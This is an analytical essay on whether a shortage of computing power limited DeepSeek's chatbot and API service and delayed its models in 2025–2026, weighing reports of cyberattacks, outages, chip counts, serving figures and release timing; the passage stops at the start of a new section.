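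XLab, the other firm, saw a different kind of attack, which NSFOCUS may have missed. It told Global Times that attacks surged on 27 and 28 January and that the attackers switched to web requests sent through intermediary computers. These are much harder to filter out because they resemble requests from real users, and any that reach the model do take up chip time. XLab said that they affected registration. An attacker needs accounts to make a chatbot write thousands of pointless answers, so it would make sense for DeepSeek to restrict new ones.

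Two botnets joined the attacks on DeepSeek early on 30 January, according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025). A botnet is a large number of hijacked devices, such as cameras and home routers, that an operator can use to attack a target. XLab counted over 100 times as many attack commands as two days earlier. Both botnets were for rent. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) cites a US criminal complaint that puts the usual attacks of one of them, RapperBot, at more than two terabits of data per second, enough to cause serious trouble for all but the best-defended targets. Most RapperBot customers could attack for no more than 60 seconds at a time, but a few who paid well could buy longer attacks. It isn't known which kind DeepSeek's attackers bought.

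The attacks were almost certainly real. Both security firms had something to gain from a dramatic story, since NSFOCUS sells protection against such attacks and XLab belongs to a security company, but they describe the same wave of reflection attacks in the last week of January. XLab's *Botnets Never Die*, a later technical study of RapperBot, repeats that the botnet attacked DeepSeek around the Chinese New Year.

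It is less clear that the attacks caused much of the trouble. The first attacks XLab recorded were on 3 January, more than two weeks before R1, and the short outage of 8 January does not fall on any of the attack days it lists for that phase. DeepSeek never said what kind of attack it had suffered and did not answer questions from TechTarget (2025). A company with overloaded servers also has a reason to mention attackers, because this sounds better than having too few machines. Limiting registrations helps against both attacks and overload. Accepting only Chinese phone numbers keeps out foreign attackers but also new American users, and DeepSeek introduced the limit within a day of reaching the top of the American charts. Landi quotes a security expert with another theory, that DeepSeek was managing sign-ups "strategically" because of international concerns about the app's security.

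The attacks can explain some of the trouble between 27 and 30 January, especially with registration, but they explain February poorly. In the notice that covered 8 to 26 February, DeepSeek wrote only that it was working hard to optimize the system, and it blamed the suspension of top-ups on server resources. The shortage was also worst during working hours, whereas XLab put the peak of the attacks between three and four in the morning on 28 January and the botnet attacks at one and two in the morning. DeepSeek later offered discounts at those hours because its machines were idle.

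### More users than anyone had planned for

A rush of users explains the timing much better. The outages began the weekend downloads more than doubled, and they became serious the day the app topped the American chart. Someone planning capacity in mid-January would have seen an app with under 300,000 downloads a week. Two weeks later it had 22 million daily users. Many had come to try R1, which takes more computing power per answer than V3.

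Too many requests for R1 may not fully explain the API outage on 27 January. R1 was working again by 11:30, but V3 did not recover until 14:21. If demand for R1 had been the only problem, V3 should have recovered first. DeepSeek may have moved machines from V3 to R1, or V3 may have had a fault, but the notices are not enough to establish which.

After the first days, DeepSeek's trouble looks like an ordinary capacity shortage. Service was worst in the daytime and there was spare capacity at night, and this pattern continued after top-ups reopened.

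It is unclear why DeepSeek was able to end the suspension. Kwong Wah Yit Poh's *DeepSeek时隔近3周 重启API充值服务* (2025), in a Malaysian newspaper, cites a person close to DeepSeek who said that resources had perhaps been insufficient earlier. This person denied a rumour that the app allowed each user only one question an hour, and said that busy messages had become rarer because the team kept improving the system's architecture to support many users with fewer resources. If that's right, better software at least partly substituted for new chips. This is some evidence for the engineering explanation, but the source is anonymous and would want DeepSeek's engineers to look good.

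Demand on DeepSeek's own machines may also have eased because other companies, including Tencent and the American search company Perplexity, were starting to offer its models. DeepSeek had commercial reasons to resume top-ups even if it had gained little capacity. It resumed them on the day Alibaba previewed a rival reasoning model, QwQ-Max, and ByteDance said it was testing one of its own. The resumption is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek had found more chips.

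### Too little time to buy chips

The suspension lasted 19 days and the acknowledged trouble about a month. In any country, that is little time to order servers, have them delivered and install them in a data centre with enough power. An American company that had planned for a small audience and got 22 million daily users would probably have had similar trouble. The episode shows that DeepSeek had too few machines serving users, but not whether it could have bought more, since it hardly had time to try.

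Renting computing power is faster, so it is more revealing that DeepSeek apparently did not solve the problem that way. Chinese cloud companies were offering its models to their own customers within weeks, so China had suitable chips and some were available for this work. Perhaps the cloud companies preferred to sell access to DeepSeek's free model themselves rather than rent machines to DeepSeek. DeepSeek may also have been unwilling to pay for capacity it might not need in April, or to move a system that its engineers had tuned for their own data centres. Only the first of these reasons involves scarcity, since a cloud company with plenty of idle chips would both sell the model and rent out machines.

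US rules still allowed DeepSeek to order H20 chips that month. If export controls contributed to the shortage, they did so mostly by leaving the company with fewer or weaker chips before the rush began. How much that mattered depends on how many chips DeepSeek had and how many it was using for research. It did not publish figures on its serving machines until days after top-ups reopened. A lack of time does not explain the capacity limits that DeepSeek still had in November 2026.

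## How many chips DeepSeek used for serving, and what it kept for research

On 1 March 2025, four days after it reopened top-ups, DeepSeek published figures for one day of serving V3 and R1. Usage peaked at 278 nodes, or 2,224 H800 chips, which is a small number for one of the world's most popular apps. Most estimates of DeepSeek's total stock are several times larger. If those estimates are right, DeepSeek used chips for research that it could have used to serve its users.

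### One day of serving

DeepSeek's *Day 6* covers the 24 hours from noon on 27 February, Beijing time. (智东西 (2025), a Chinese technology news site, reports the same totals for a period from midnight to midnight.) DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 nodes, which processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens for all users of the website, app and API. Each answer appeared at an average of 20 to 22 tokens per second.

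DeepSeek uses separate nodes for reading prompts and writing answers. It did not publish how many nodes did each job, but it gave the average speed of each kind, which is enough to calculate the numbers.

| | Reading prompts | Writing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in 24 hours | 608 billion | 168 billion |
| Tokens per second, all nodes | 7.04 million | 1.94 million |
| Tokens per second, one node | 73,700 | 14,800 |
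| Nodes needed on average | about 96 | about 131 |

That makes 227 nodes, practically the same as the reported average. The match is partly expected, since DeepSeek presumably calculated the speeds by dividing the day's tokens by the time its nodes spent on them. But it confirms that the speeds are averages from a real working day, not test records, so they are a fair basis for estimating how many nodes a different load would need. Generating output took 58% of the nodes, even though there were 3.6 times as many input tokens as output tokens.

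Caching covered 342 billion of the 608 billion input tokens, so processing the input took much less computing power. If the cached tokens took none, the same input would have needed about 218 nodes without the cache, instead of 96.

The figures also show that DeepSeek batched requests heavily. At 21 tokens per second per answer, its machines were writing about 93,000 answers at any moment, or roughly 700 on each writing node. The app had about 22 million daily users at the end of January. If it still had that many a month later, each chip served around 10,000 people a day.

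DeepSeek put its costs at $87,072 for the day, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. At R1's daytime prices, all those tokens would have brought in $562,027, about six and a half times as much. DeepSeek said its actual revenue was substantially lower, because the chatbot was free, V3 was cheaper than R1 and customers got discounts at night.

Even so, the figures suggest that DeepSeek's API prices were high enough to pay for more machines. At V3's daytime prices, the same tokens would have earned about $279,000, still more than three times the cost of renting the chips. Patel and colleagues had estimated a month earlier that DeepSeek was selling inference at cost. That may have been roughly true of the whole service, including free users, but API customers who paid the daytime price more than covered the chips' rent. The $2 rent leaves out salaries and research, so DeepSeek as a company may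 not have made a profit.

### What twice the demand would have needed

If DeepSeek had received twice as many requests of the same kind and answered them at the same speed, it would have needed about 454 nodes on average and 556 at the peak. At the peak, it would have been short by 278 nodes, or 2,224 chips.

Moving users to the night could not have closed that gap. If requests had arrived evenly over the 24 hours, the 278 nodes could have handled about 23% more than they did that day, and none of them would have been free for research at night. The night-time discount could therefore relieve a modest shortage, but it could not free enough capacity to serve twice the demand.

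Longer answers would also have strained the service, and could have left DeepSeek short of computing power even with no new users. If users had sent the same prompts but received answers twice as long, for example because they switched from V3 to R1, DeepSeek would have needed another 131 writing nodes on average.

Renting 278 more nodes around the clock at $2 per chip-hour would have cost about $107,000 a day. DeepSeek could have covered this by selling 19% of the additional tokens at R1's daytime prices and giving the rest away. It did not publish what share of its tokens customers paid for, so it isn't clear whether the expansion would have covered its cost. But 19% is a fairly low share, so a company that wanted revenue and could rent suitable chips at $2 an hour would have had a good reason to try.

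Better software could have reduced the number of nodes, and the possible gains are largest when a model is new. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report a hundredfold improvement in serving performance within 26 days of the release of DeepSeek's V4. Much of that presumably came from a poor starting point, since outsiders were still adapting their software to the model. By late February 2025, DeepSeek's engineers had been serving V3 for two months and had already made most of the obvious improvements, so they probably could not have doubled their throughput quickly.

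### Why capacity comes in blocks

DeepSeek could not simply add one server whenever it was one server short. This follows from the design of its models.

V3 and R1 each have 671 billion parameters but use only about 37 billion of them for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Most of the parameters belong to "experts", parts of the model that specialise during training. In nearly every layer, each token uses eight of 256 experts, plus one additional expert shared by all tokens.

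This saves a lot of arithmetic but makes batching harder. Each layer selects eight of its 256 experts for each token, so an average expert receives only one token in 32. For each expert to work on 256 tokens at once, the whole system has to process about 8,000. A small batch saves little because different users' tokens need different experts, and the chip has to fetch each one from memory. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) makes the general point that, in models of this kind, batching spreads the work of fetching the shared parameters but not the work of fetching the experts.

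DeepSeek spreads the experts over many chips, so each chip keeps only a few, and the network carries tokens from thousands of users to whichever chip has the expert they need. In February 2025, a block for reading prompts had four nodes and a block for writing answers had 18. Every chip in a writing block held two of the selectable experts and a copy of the shared one. At the average speeds, a writing block wrote about 12,700 answers at once.

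The 144 chips of a writing block have 288 places for selectable experts, 32 more than the model needs. DeepSeek fills the extra places with second copies of the busiest experts, because one overloaded chip could hold up the whole block. The technical report describes adjusting the copies periodically, for example every ten minutes.

Nine writing blocks and 29 reading blocks would add up to exactly 278 nodes, the reported peak, and would divide the work in almost the same proportion as the averages in the table. DeepSeek did not confirm that split. If it is right, the next step up would have been another writing block and three reading blocks to supply it, which would add 30 nodes, or 240 chips, for about 11% more capacity. The nodes in a block also have to be on the same fast network. DeepSeek's were connected at 400 gigabits per second, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei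 CloudMatrix384* (2025). Eighteen spare nodes scattered across several data centres would therefore be of little use as a writing block.

DeepSeek could have used smaller blocks, but they would have been less efficient. At one byte per parameter, roughly the precision DeepSeek used, the model takes up about 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes in a node of eight 80-gigabyte chips. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* describes a compressed version of R1, about 400 gigabytes in size, that runs on one such node, which costs around $350,000. DeepSeek could therefore have added one node at a time if it had accepted lower throughput and perhaps slightly worse answers. It had already reduced the size of its blocks since its December 2024 technical report, which gives a minimum of 40 nodes for writing answers, more than twice the number in the blocks it used two months later.

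Changing the size of a block while it runs is also slow. Feng, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FastEEP* with a much smaller DeepSeek model. Bringing one chip into service took 126 seconds. Loading the model's weights took only ten of those, and the rest went on starting programs, setting up communication between the chips and preparing the calculations. Expanding a running group from four chips to eight with existing software took 75 seconds, and the service was completely unavailable for 44 of them. The researchers' own system made such changes in about four to 13 seconds.

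Delays of a minute or two matter when demand jumps, but they do not explain why DeepSeek refused payments for 19 days or why its service was still slow that summer. DeepSeek was already moving nodes between serving users and research every day. The block structure mostly explains why a few spare nodes would not have helped much, but a company that can get a few hundred chips on one network can still add capacity.

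### How many other chips there were

DeepSeek said that it served users "across all nodes" during the day. Taken literally, this would mean that the company had only 278 H800 nodes and did research on them only when the load fell.

That is hard to believe. The difference between the peak and the average is about 51 nodes, so research would have had the equivalent of 410 chips working around the clock. With that many chips, the final training run of V3 alone would have taken more than nine months. Patel and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek boasted in job advertisements of access to tens of thousands of chips. Job advertisements aren't reliable counts, but it would be strange for a company with 2,224 chips to claim that many.

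"All nodes" more likely means all the nodes assigned to serving V3 and R1. These nodes were all in use at the daily peak, which fits DeepSeek's warning that week that resources would remain tight during the day. Their number doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek had elsewhere.

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's total stock, from Patel and colleagues, is around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips as of January 2025. They thought DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had ordered many more H20s. If that breakdown is right, about 30,000 of the chips would be the weaker H20s, some of which may not have arrived yet. Others turned the estimate into the much bigger claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Wccftech's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs* attributes this claim to the chief executive of an AI company, but Patel and colleagues explicitly reject it.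 DeepSeek also shared its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came from, which used some of them for trading.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a lower figure. He told investors in May 2026 that the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, and that most of the hardware had arrived in the previous two months, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. That would mean DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 before the spring of 2026.

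The number comes from a leaked talk and may be wrong. The news site Huxiu warns in *梁文锋投资者交流会* (虎嗅网, 2026) that the transcript came from speech recognition, that its figures may contain errors, and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, a report for China's National Business Daily, say that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed it as genuine. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, say only that the viral comments were widely attributed to Liang.

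The table shows how much of its stock DeepSeek would have used for serving at the February peak under each estimate.

| Estimate of DeepSeek's stock | Chips | Share serving users at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| "All nodes" taken literally | 2,224 | 100% |
| Liang's figure, without the deliveries of spring 2026 | Under 10,000 | Over 22% |
| Patel and colleagues, H800s only | About 10,000 | 22% |
| Patel and colleagues, H800s and H100s | About 20,000 | 11% |
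| Patel and colleagues, including H20s | About 50,000 | 4% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Liang's "equivalents" may count an H20 as a fraction of a chip, and he may have left out machines that belong to High-Flyer. But the two accounts are hard to reconcile even without the H20s. Patel and colleagues count about 20,000 H800s and H100s together, and the two chips have the same processing power. Both counts could be wrong. Liang is raising money for computing power and his suppliers face American scrutiny, so he has reasons to give a low number. Patel and colleagues were trying to count a secretive company's chips from outside.

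DeepSeek's statement that it served V3 and R1 entirely on H800s counts against the highest estimate. H20s are better suited to generating answers, so a company with tens of thousands of them would normally use them to serve users, especially during a shortage. Perhaps the H20s were still on order, DeepSeek was using them to generate answers for reinforcement learning, or it had far fewer than 30,000.

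Serving probably took a minority of DeepSeek's chips even at the busiest hour, but the share could have been as low as a twentieth or closer to a half. If DeepSeek had 10,000 H800s, it could have doubled its serving capacity by taking 29% of the H800s it was using for other things. If it had 4,500, doubling capacity would have meant stopping nearly all other work on them.

### A slow service by choice

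By the summer of 2025 the rush was over, but the service was still poor. Zhou and colleagues used data from May to compare DeepSeek's own API with those of other companies that ran R1. Some charged the same as DeepSeek and returned the first token much sooner. Microsoft's cloud service cost two and a half times as much but started its answers 25 seconds sooner. Others charged the same as DeepSeek but accepted more than two and a half times as much text as its limit of 64,000 tokens. After DeepSeek updated R1 at the end of May, almost all the other providers took less than five seconds to start an answer.

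DeepSeek generated about 25 tokens per second, little faster than in February. That is faster than most people read, but if R1 uses 3,000 tokens for reasoning, the user waits two minutes before the answer begins.

Users responded by going elsewhere. Visits to DeepSeek's website fell, while use of R1 and V3 through other providers grew almost twentyfold after R1's release. DeepSeek's share of the two models' traffic shrank every month. Most of these numbers come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to different providers, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese use is poorly tracked. Their data are therefore better evidence about DeepSeek's users abroad than about those in China.

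Zhou and colleagues attribute the slow service to very large batches and call it "an active decision by DeepSeek" to save chips for research. The February figures support the claim about large batches, since 700 simultaneous answers per node is a lot, but they don't show why DeepSeek batched so heavily. A company with no chips to spare for research would do the same.

The fall in traffic is better evidence that DeepSeek's slow service was a choice. When users leave an overloaded service, those who remain should get faster answers unless the company takes machines away. DeepSeek's website lost visitors but its API stayed slow, which suggests that the company gave the spare capacity to its researchers. This argument would fail if use in China, which the data mostly leave out, was growing at the same time.

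Liang's leaked talk supports the same reading. He told investors that when users suddenly arrived around the Chinese New Year of 2025, DeepSeek did not try to keep them or make money from them. He thought that spending heavily to compete with ByteDance for users could have worked, but he regarded them as sesame seeds compared with the watermelons still to come. In the version reported by 李 and 温, he added that DeepSeek at one point didn't even want to maintain the service for those users but couldn't drive them away. Liang was speaking more than a year later and trying to raise money, so he had a reason to present a missed opportunity as a deliberate strategy. But investors usually want a company to keep its customers, so it would be strange to invent this account for them.

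With plenty of chips, DeepSeek would hardly have had to choose between its users and its researchers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 386,000 H100s in 2024. DeepSeek's whole serving pool would have been about 0.6% of that, so OpenAI could have doubled a pool of that size with little effect on its research. Doubling it would have taken another 22% of DeepSeek's H800s, if it had 10,000 of them. Zhou and colleagues themselves note that Google, which has a great deal of computing power, offers very high request limits on its coding tool for free.

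Having fewer chips made it harder for DeepSeek to provide good service, but more chips might not have improved it. Liang said in the same talk that bigger models work better, and that DeepSeek lacked the computing power to reach the point where this stops being true. A company that believes this can use almost any number of additional chips for research. But he also told the investors that DeepSeek had worked hard to serve the users who came in early 2025, even though it was not trying to keep them. If that is true, DeepSeek would have used at least some of the additional chips to serve users.

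## Whether a lack of computing power delayed DeepSeek's next models

DeepSeek previewed V4 on 24 April 2026, 16 months after it released V3 in December 2024. That is a longer gap than one would expect if DeepSeek kept most of its chips for research. Many news reports blamed export controls or Huawei's chips. There is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek had trouble with training, but hardly any that it held back a finished model because it lacked machines to serve it.

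### A deadline DeepSeek never announced

R2 was the expected successor to R1. Reuters reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek had planned to release R2 in early May but now wanted it out as early as possible. The story, which Dawn published as *DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model as China goes all in* (2025), cites two people familiar with the company for the new timing. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

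In public, DeepSeek only denied release dates for R2. When a rumour in March put the release on the 17th, the company's account for business enquiries called it "fake news" in user groups, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Officially Denies the Claim that 'R2 Will Be Released'* (2025). In August, a person familiar with the company's plans denied that R2 would appear between the 15th and the 30th, and TechNode (2025) noted that DeepSeek had yet to announce a launch date. R2 was therefore late only by a deadline that anonymous sources had given, which may have been more a hope than a plan.

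DeepSeek did release other models in 2025: an updated R1 in late May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. V3.1 can answer either directly or after reasoning, which reduces the need for a separate reasoning model. That may be why the next big release was V4 and not R2.

Forecasts for V4 were not much better. The Information reported on 9 January 2026 that the model would launch in the coming weeks, but it launched 15 weeks later. Liang Wenfeng had told staff to expect it in late April, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* (2026), and that forecast was correct. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2026) gives no reason for the timing and asks readers to rely only on its official accounts.

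The gap between V3 and V4 is a better measure of delay because it doesn't depend on leaks. That gap is long for a company that released V3 and R1 within four weeks of each other.

### How a serving shortage became a training shortage

A developer may release a model late because it has too few usable chips for training or too few machines to serve users. It may also have enough computing power for both but find that the model isn't good enough to release. News reports often confused these causes of delay.

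On 26 June 2025, The Information reported that Liang was dissatisfied with R2's performance and had not set a release date. It also reported that Chinese cloud companies might not have enough Nvidia chips to host R2 if it became as popular as R1. Most of their customers were running R1 on H20s, which the US government had restricted in April. *DeepSeek's R2 AI Model Could Create Too Much Demand for Nvidia Chips* (Sophia, 2025), a summary for Reuters, reports the two claims separately.

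The Information's headline, though, was "DeepSeek's Progress Stalled by U.S. Export Controls", and other outlets presented a warning about serving users as an explanation for slow development. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek’s newest model delayed by GPU export restrictions* (2025) said that DeepSeek could not improve R2 with its limited number of chips. A June report by TechNode (2025) also blamed the H20 restrictions for delaying R2's development.

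The H20 restriction probably wasn't why DeepSeek missed a release in early May. It came less than a month earlier, when most of the training should have been over, and it didn't take away any chips DeepSeek already had. But it could easily have made R2 harder to host.

### Failed training on Huawei's chips

In August 2025, the Financial Times reported a different cause for R2's delay, technical problems with Huawei's chips. After R1's success, Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train R2 on them but ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still did not complete a successful training run, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles* (2025). DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and planned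 to use Ascend chips for serving. *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025) reports that the newspaper's three sources considered this the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch.

It makes sense that Huawei's chips would be more useful for serving than for training. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates, and one unstable connection can interrupt the whole run. A serving machine that fails loses only the requests it was handling. Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Nvidia's GB300 does the work of eight to ten of Huawei's recent Ascend chips in training but only three to five in serving.

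When V4 came out, the Chinese news site 36Kr published a similar account, translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026). 36Kr attributed the delay to moving the training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's and to changes in how DeepSeek made decisions. It also mentioned a serious training failure in mid-2025, when staff disagreed about the direction of training. This is probably the same failure that the Financial Times described in its story about R2. The two accounts may not be independent, since 36Kr's reporters and sources had presumably read the earlier story.

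It is debatable whether a lack of computing power caused the delay, because DeepSeek had working Nvidia chips and lost time trying to use others. Pressure from Beijing was the immediate cause. Export controls contributed indirectly by giving both Beijing and DeepSeek a reason to want an alternative to Nvidia.

The Information reported on 29 August 2025 that DeepSeek had nonetheless decided to train some of its models on Huawei's chips. Huawei later said that its chips had been used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Cunningham points out that Huawei did not specify which part, and that the evidence does not show that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for the initial training, the most expensive stage. ChinaTalk concludes that V4 still depended on Nvidia chips for training. In December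 2025, The Information cited six people who said that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation.

The table also includes two weaker accounts. The Chinese outlet Mydrivers blamed R2's delay on poor training data and a severe shortage of high-end chips. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said DeepSeek had spent months adapting its software to Ascend chips instead of releasing models quickly, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026).

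| Reported by | Claim | Cause it supports | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, June 2025 | Liang was dissatisfied with R2 | Results not good enough | Fair: two people with knowledge of the situation |
| The Information, June 2025 | Cloud companies lacked chips to host R2 | Too little computing to serve | Good for the shortage, which the cloud companies' employees could see themselves, but not for an effect on the release date |
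| Financial Times, August 2025 | Training on Huawei chips failed | Too little usable computing to train | Fairly good: three people, and a similar account later |
| Mydrivers, cited by TrendForce, August 2025 | Scarce chips and poor data slowed R2 | Too little computing to train; results not good enough | Weak: unspecified industry sources |
| 36Kr, translated by ChinaTalk, April 2026 | A training failure and the move to Huawei delayed V4 | Too little usable computing to train | Fair: insiders, but perhaps influenced by earlier reports |
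| CCTV-affiliated account, cited by Bloomberg, April 2026 | DeepSeek took months to adapt to Huawei chips | Training or serving | Weak: no insiders cited, and a political interest in the story |

### How long V4 should have taken to train

The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to the number of parameters it uses for each token multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives figures of 49 billion and 33 trillion for V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, so training it took about three times as much computation.

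If V4-Pro's final training run had been as efficient as V3's, it would have taken about 8.2 million chip-hours on H800s, or 34 days on 10,000 of them. If DeepSeek had roughly that many chips, the final run would account for very little of the 16-month gap between the two models.

However, Cunningham thinks the final run may be a fifth or less of the computing that goes into developing a model, once experiments and later training are included. On that assumption, developing V4-Pro would have taken 10,000 H800s at least five and a half months. A failed run or work on other models would add to this. A shortage of chips for research could therefore have delayed V4 by months, mainly by limiting how many ideas DeepSeek could test at once.

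Chinese chips could handle a training run of this size by 2026, but it took a lot of them. The delivery company Meituan said it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham estimates that LongCat 2.0 needed about as much computing as V4-Pro, and he thinks the final run took about 33 days.

DeepSeek's own papers are the best evidence that it wanted more computing power for training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model made by training V3.1 on about 946 billion more tokens, some 6% of the number used to train V3. This takes much less computing than training a new model from scratch. DeepSeek wrote that V3.2 knew less about the world than the best closed models because of "fewer total training FLOPs", meaning fewer arithmetic operations, and that it planned to use more computing for initial training. It did not say that it had been unable to get more chips. However,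 36Kr reported that DeepSeek postponed training a model that would generate more than text, mainly because it lacked computing power and cash.

### A model that was not good enough

Liang could have been dissatisfied with R2 even if he had plenty of chips, because bad data or a failed idea can also spoil a model. But too little training also makes a model worse, so his dissatisfaction could itself have resulted from a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek reported that V3.2 kept improving as it used more computing power for reinforcement learning, which by then took over 10% as much as the initial training. R2 may also have needed more reinforcement learning.

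If Liang was waiting for a model as good as the best American ones, he released V4 before reaching that goal. DeepSeek itself put V4-Pro about three to six months behind the leading American models in reasoning. Trivium China's *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026) found it clearly behind those models and not obviously better than its best Chinese rivals. V4 was also only a preview, and DeepSeek was still improving V4-Flash with further training in July.

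DeepSeek may have had less freedom to wait by then. A week before the release, The Information reported that DeepSeek was trying to raise money from outside investors for the first time. Having a new model to show investors helps a company raise money, though no source says the fundraising determined the release date.

### Whether DeepSeek waited for machines to serve its models

A company that lacks the computing power to serve a new model can wait until it has more, or release the model and ration access. It can also publish the weights and let others do most of the serving, as DeepSeek did with V3, R1 and V4. The cloud companies' shortage in June 2025 made publishing the weights less attractive for R2, because the companies hosting it would have been overloaded too. DeepSeek was already sending some of them technical specifications so they could prepare. But Liang had not yet approved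 R2, so the shortage was not holding up a finished model.

The case that a lack of serving capacity delayed the release is somewhat stronger for V4. If DeepSeek spent months adapting its software so that V4 could answer users on Huawei chips, it postponed the release to gain serving capacity. The CCTV-affiliated account can be read that way, but 36Kr wrote specifically about training software. DeepSeek also released V4-Pro with limited throughput, before the Huawei machines it was counting on had shipped in volume, so it evidently did not wait until it could serve the model properly.

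Serving users can slow training by occupying chips, but it probably didn't slow DeepSeek's by much. If DeepSeek had 10,000 H800s, and the 2,224 that served users at the peak in February 2025 were never used for research, even at night, V4-Pro's final run would have taken 44 days instead of 34. The whole development effort would have taken about seven weeks longer.

The cost of serving had a clearer effect on what DeepSeek built. It trained V3.2 to keep its reasoning short to reduce costs and waiting times. It also made an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, with a weaker penalty for length. On programming contest problems, Speciale achieved a rating of 2,701, compared with 2,386 for V3.2, but used 77,000 output tokens instead of 42,000. DeepSeek could therefore make a better model than its standard one, but each answer would have taken much more computing. V4 saves more on serving. With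 a million tokens of text, V4-Pro's cache takes up 10% as much memory as V3.2's. Research on such savings takes time, so a shortage of serving capacity may have delayed V4 a little by changing what DeepSeek's researchers worked on.

In November 2026, Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) described a wider slowdown in Chinese model releases, under a headline about computing constraints. Its summary line mentions the slowdown but gives no count or period for comparison. The article opens with new limits on DeepSeek's chatbot, which the app attributed to insufficient computing power, but these are evidence about serving users rather than releasing models. Caixin had also reported a multimodal model from DeepSeek in August and a three-trillion-parameter model from Moonshot in October, three months after Kimi K3. Releases may have slowed, but this evidence is not enough to show that they did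 or that a lack of chips was the reason.

DeepSeek's delays are therefore only indirect evidence about its capacity to serve users. A company that struggles to get enough chips for research will also find it hard to add machines for serving users. This makes it more plausible that a chip shortage slowed DeepSeek's service, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek would have used extra chips, if it had them, to make the service faster.

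## DeepSeek's capacity limits in 2026

DeepSeek ran short of capacity again in 2026, this time without a sudden rush of new users. Use of its models grew very fast from late summer, largely because of agents, and in mid-November the company began to ration its free chatbot. In May, however, it had permanently cut the price of its best model by 75%, which would be a strange decision for a company short of computing power.

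### A price cut during a shortage

DeepSeek had a long outage in late March, about four weeks before it released V4, so demand for the new model was not the cause. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek服务已恢复，今年以来至少已有10次大范围故障* (2026) mentions long interruptions before September but gives no cause for them.

When DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April, it charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for the smaller V4-Flash. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026) reports that DeepSeek blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity" and expected V4-Pro's price to fall sharply once large numbers of Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes arrived in the second half of the year. A supernode links many Ascend chips into one machine. *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, by Chow and Chen, reports that Huawei called its whole supernode line "fully adapted"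 to V4 within hours of the release. If so, DeepSeek was short of the machines themselves rather than the software to run V4 on them.

DeepSeek cut the price of V4-Pro well before the second half of the year, making a 75% discount permanent on 23 May. A million tokens now cost between 0.025 and 6 yuan (at most about $0.83), depending on the kind of token, instead of between 0.1 and 24 yuan. A lower price attracts more requests, so the cut is the strongest evidence against the view that DeepSeek was short of machines all year.

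DeepSeek did not disclose whether more Huawei chips had arrived. It may have expected them soon and seen no point in raising the price again for a few months. Serving V4 had also become cheaper. Shan and colleagues measured a hundredfold improvement in the first 26 days, and DeepSeek announced the permanent cut on day 29. DeepSeek's own software surely improved by much less, but a fourfold improvement would have covered the whole discount. Competition may also have been a motive, since customers who found 24 yuan too expensive could switch to a rival's model or, because V4-Pro's weights are open, to another host.

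Cunningham estimates that the same Huawei chips could at best process 24 trillion tokens a day with V4-Flash or 6.9 trillion with V4-Pro, so a V4-Pro token takes about three and a half times as much computing. At launch it cost up to 12 times as much. If the price of V4-Flash stayed the same, the discount on V4-Pro brought this down to three times, close to the difference in computing. Until May, DeepSeek had apparently been charging a premium for V4-Pro to hold down demand.

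DeepSeek therefore either had enough machines for V4-Pro or preferred to limit use in other ways. Also in May, it restricted how often free users could resend requests and stopped them from uploading files in the chatbot's expert mode, according to the 21st Century Business Herald's *DeepSeek成立以来首次限制免费用户* (2026). The newspaper thinks the target was people who ran automated programs on the free chatbot to avoid paying for the API. A company would want to stop them even if it had machines to spare. On balance, the events of May make a severe shortage that month less likely.

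### Growth without a rush

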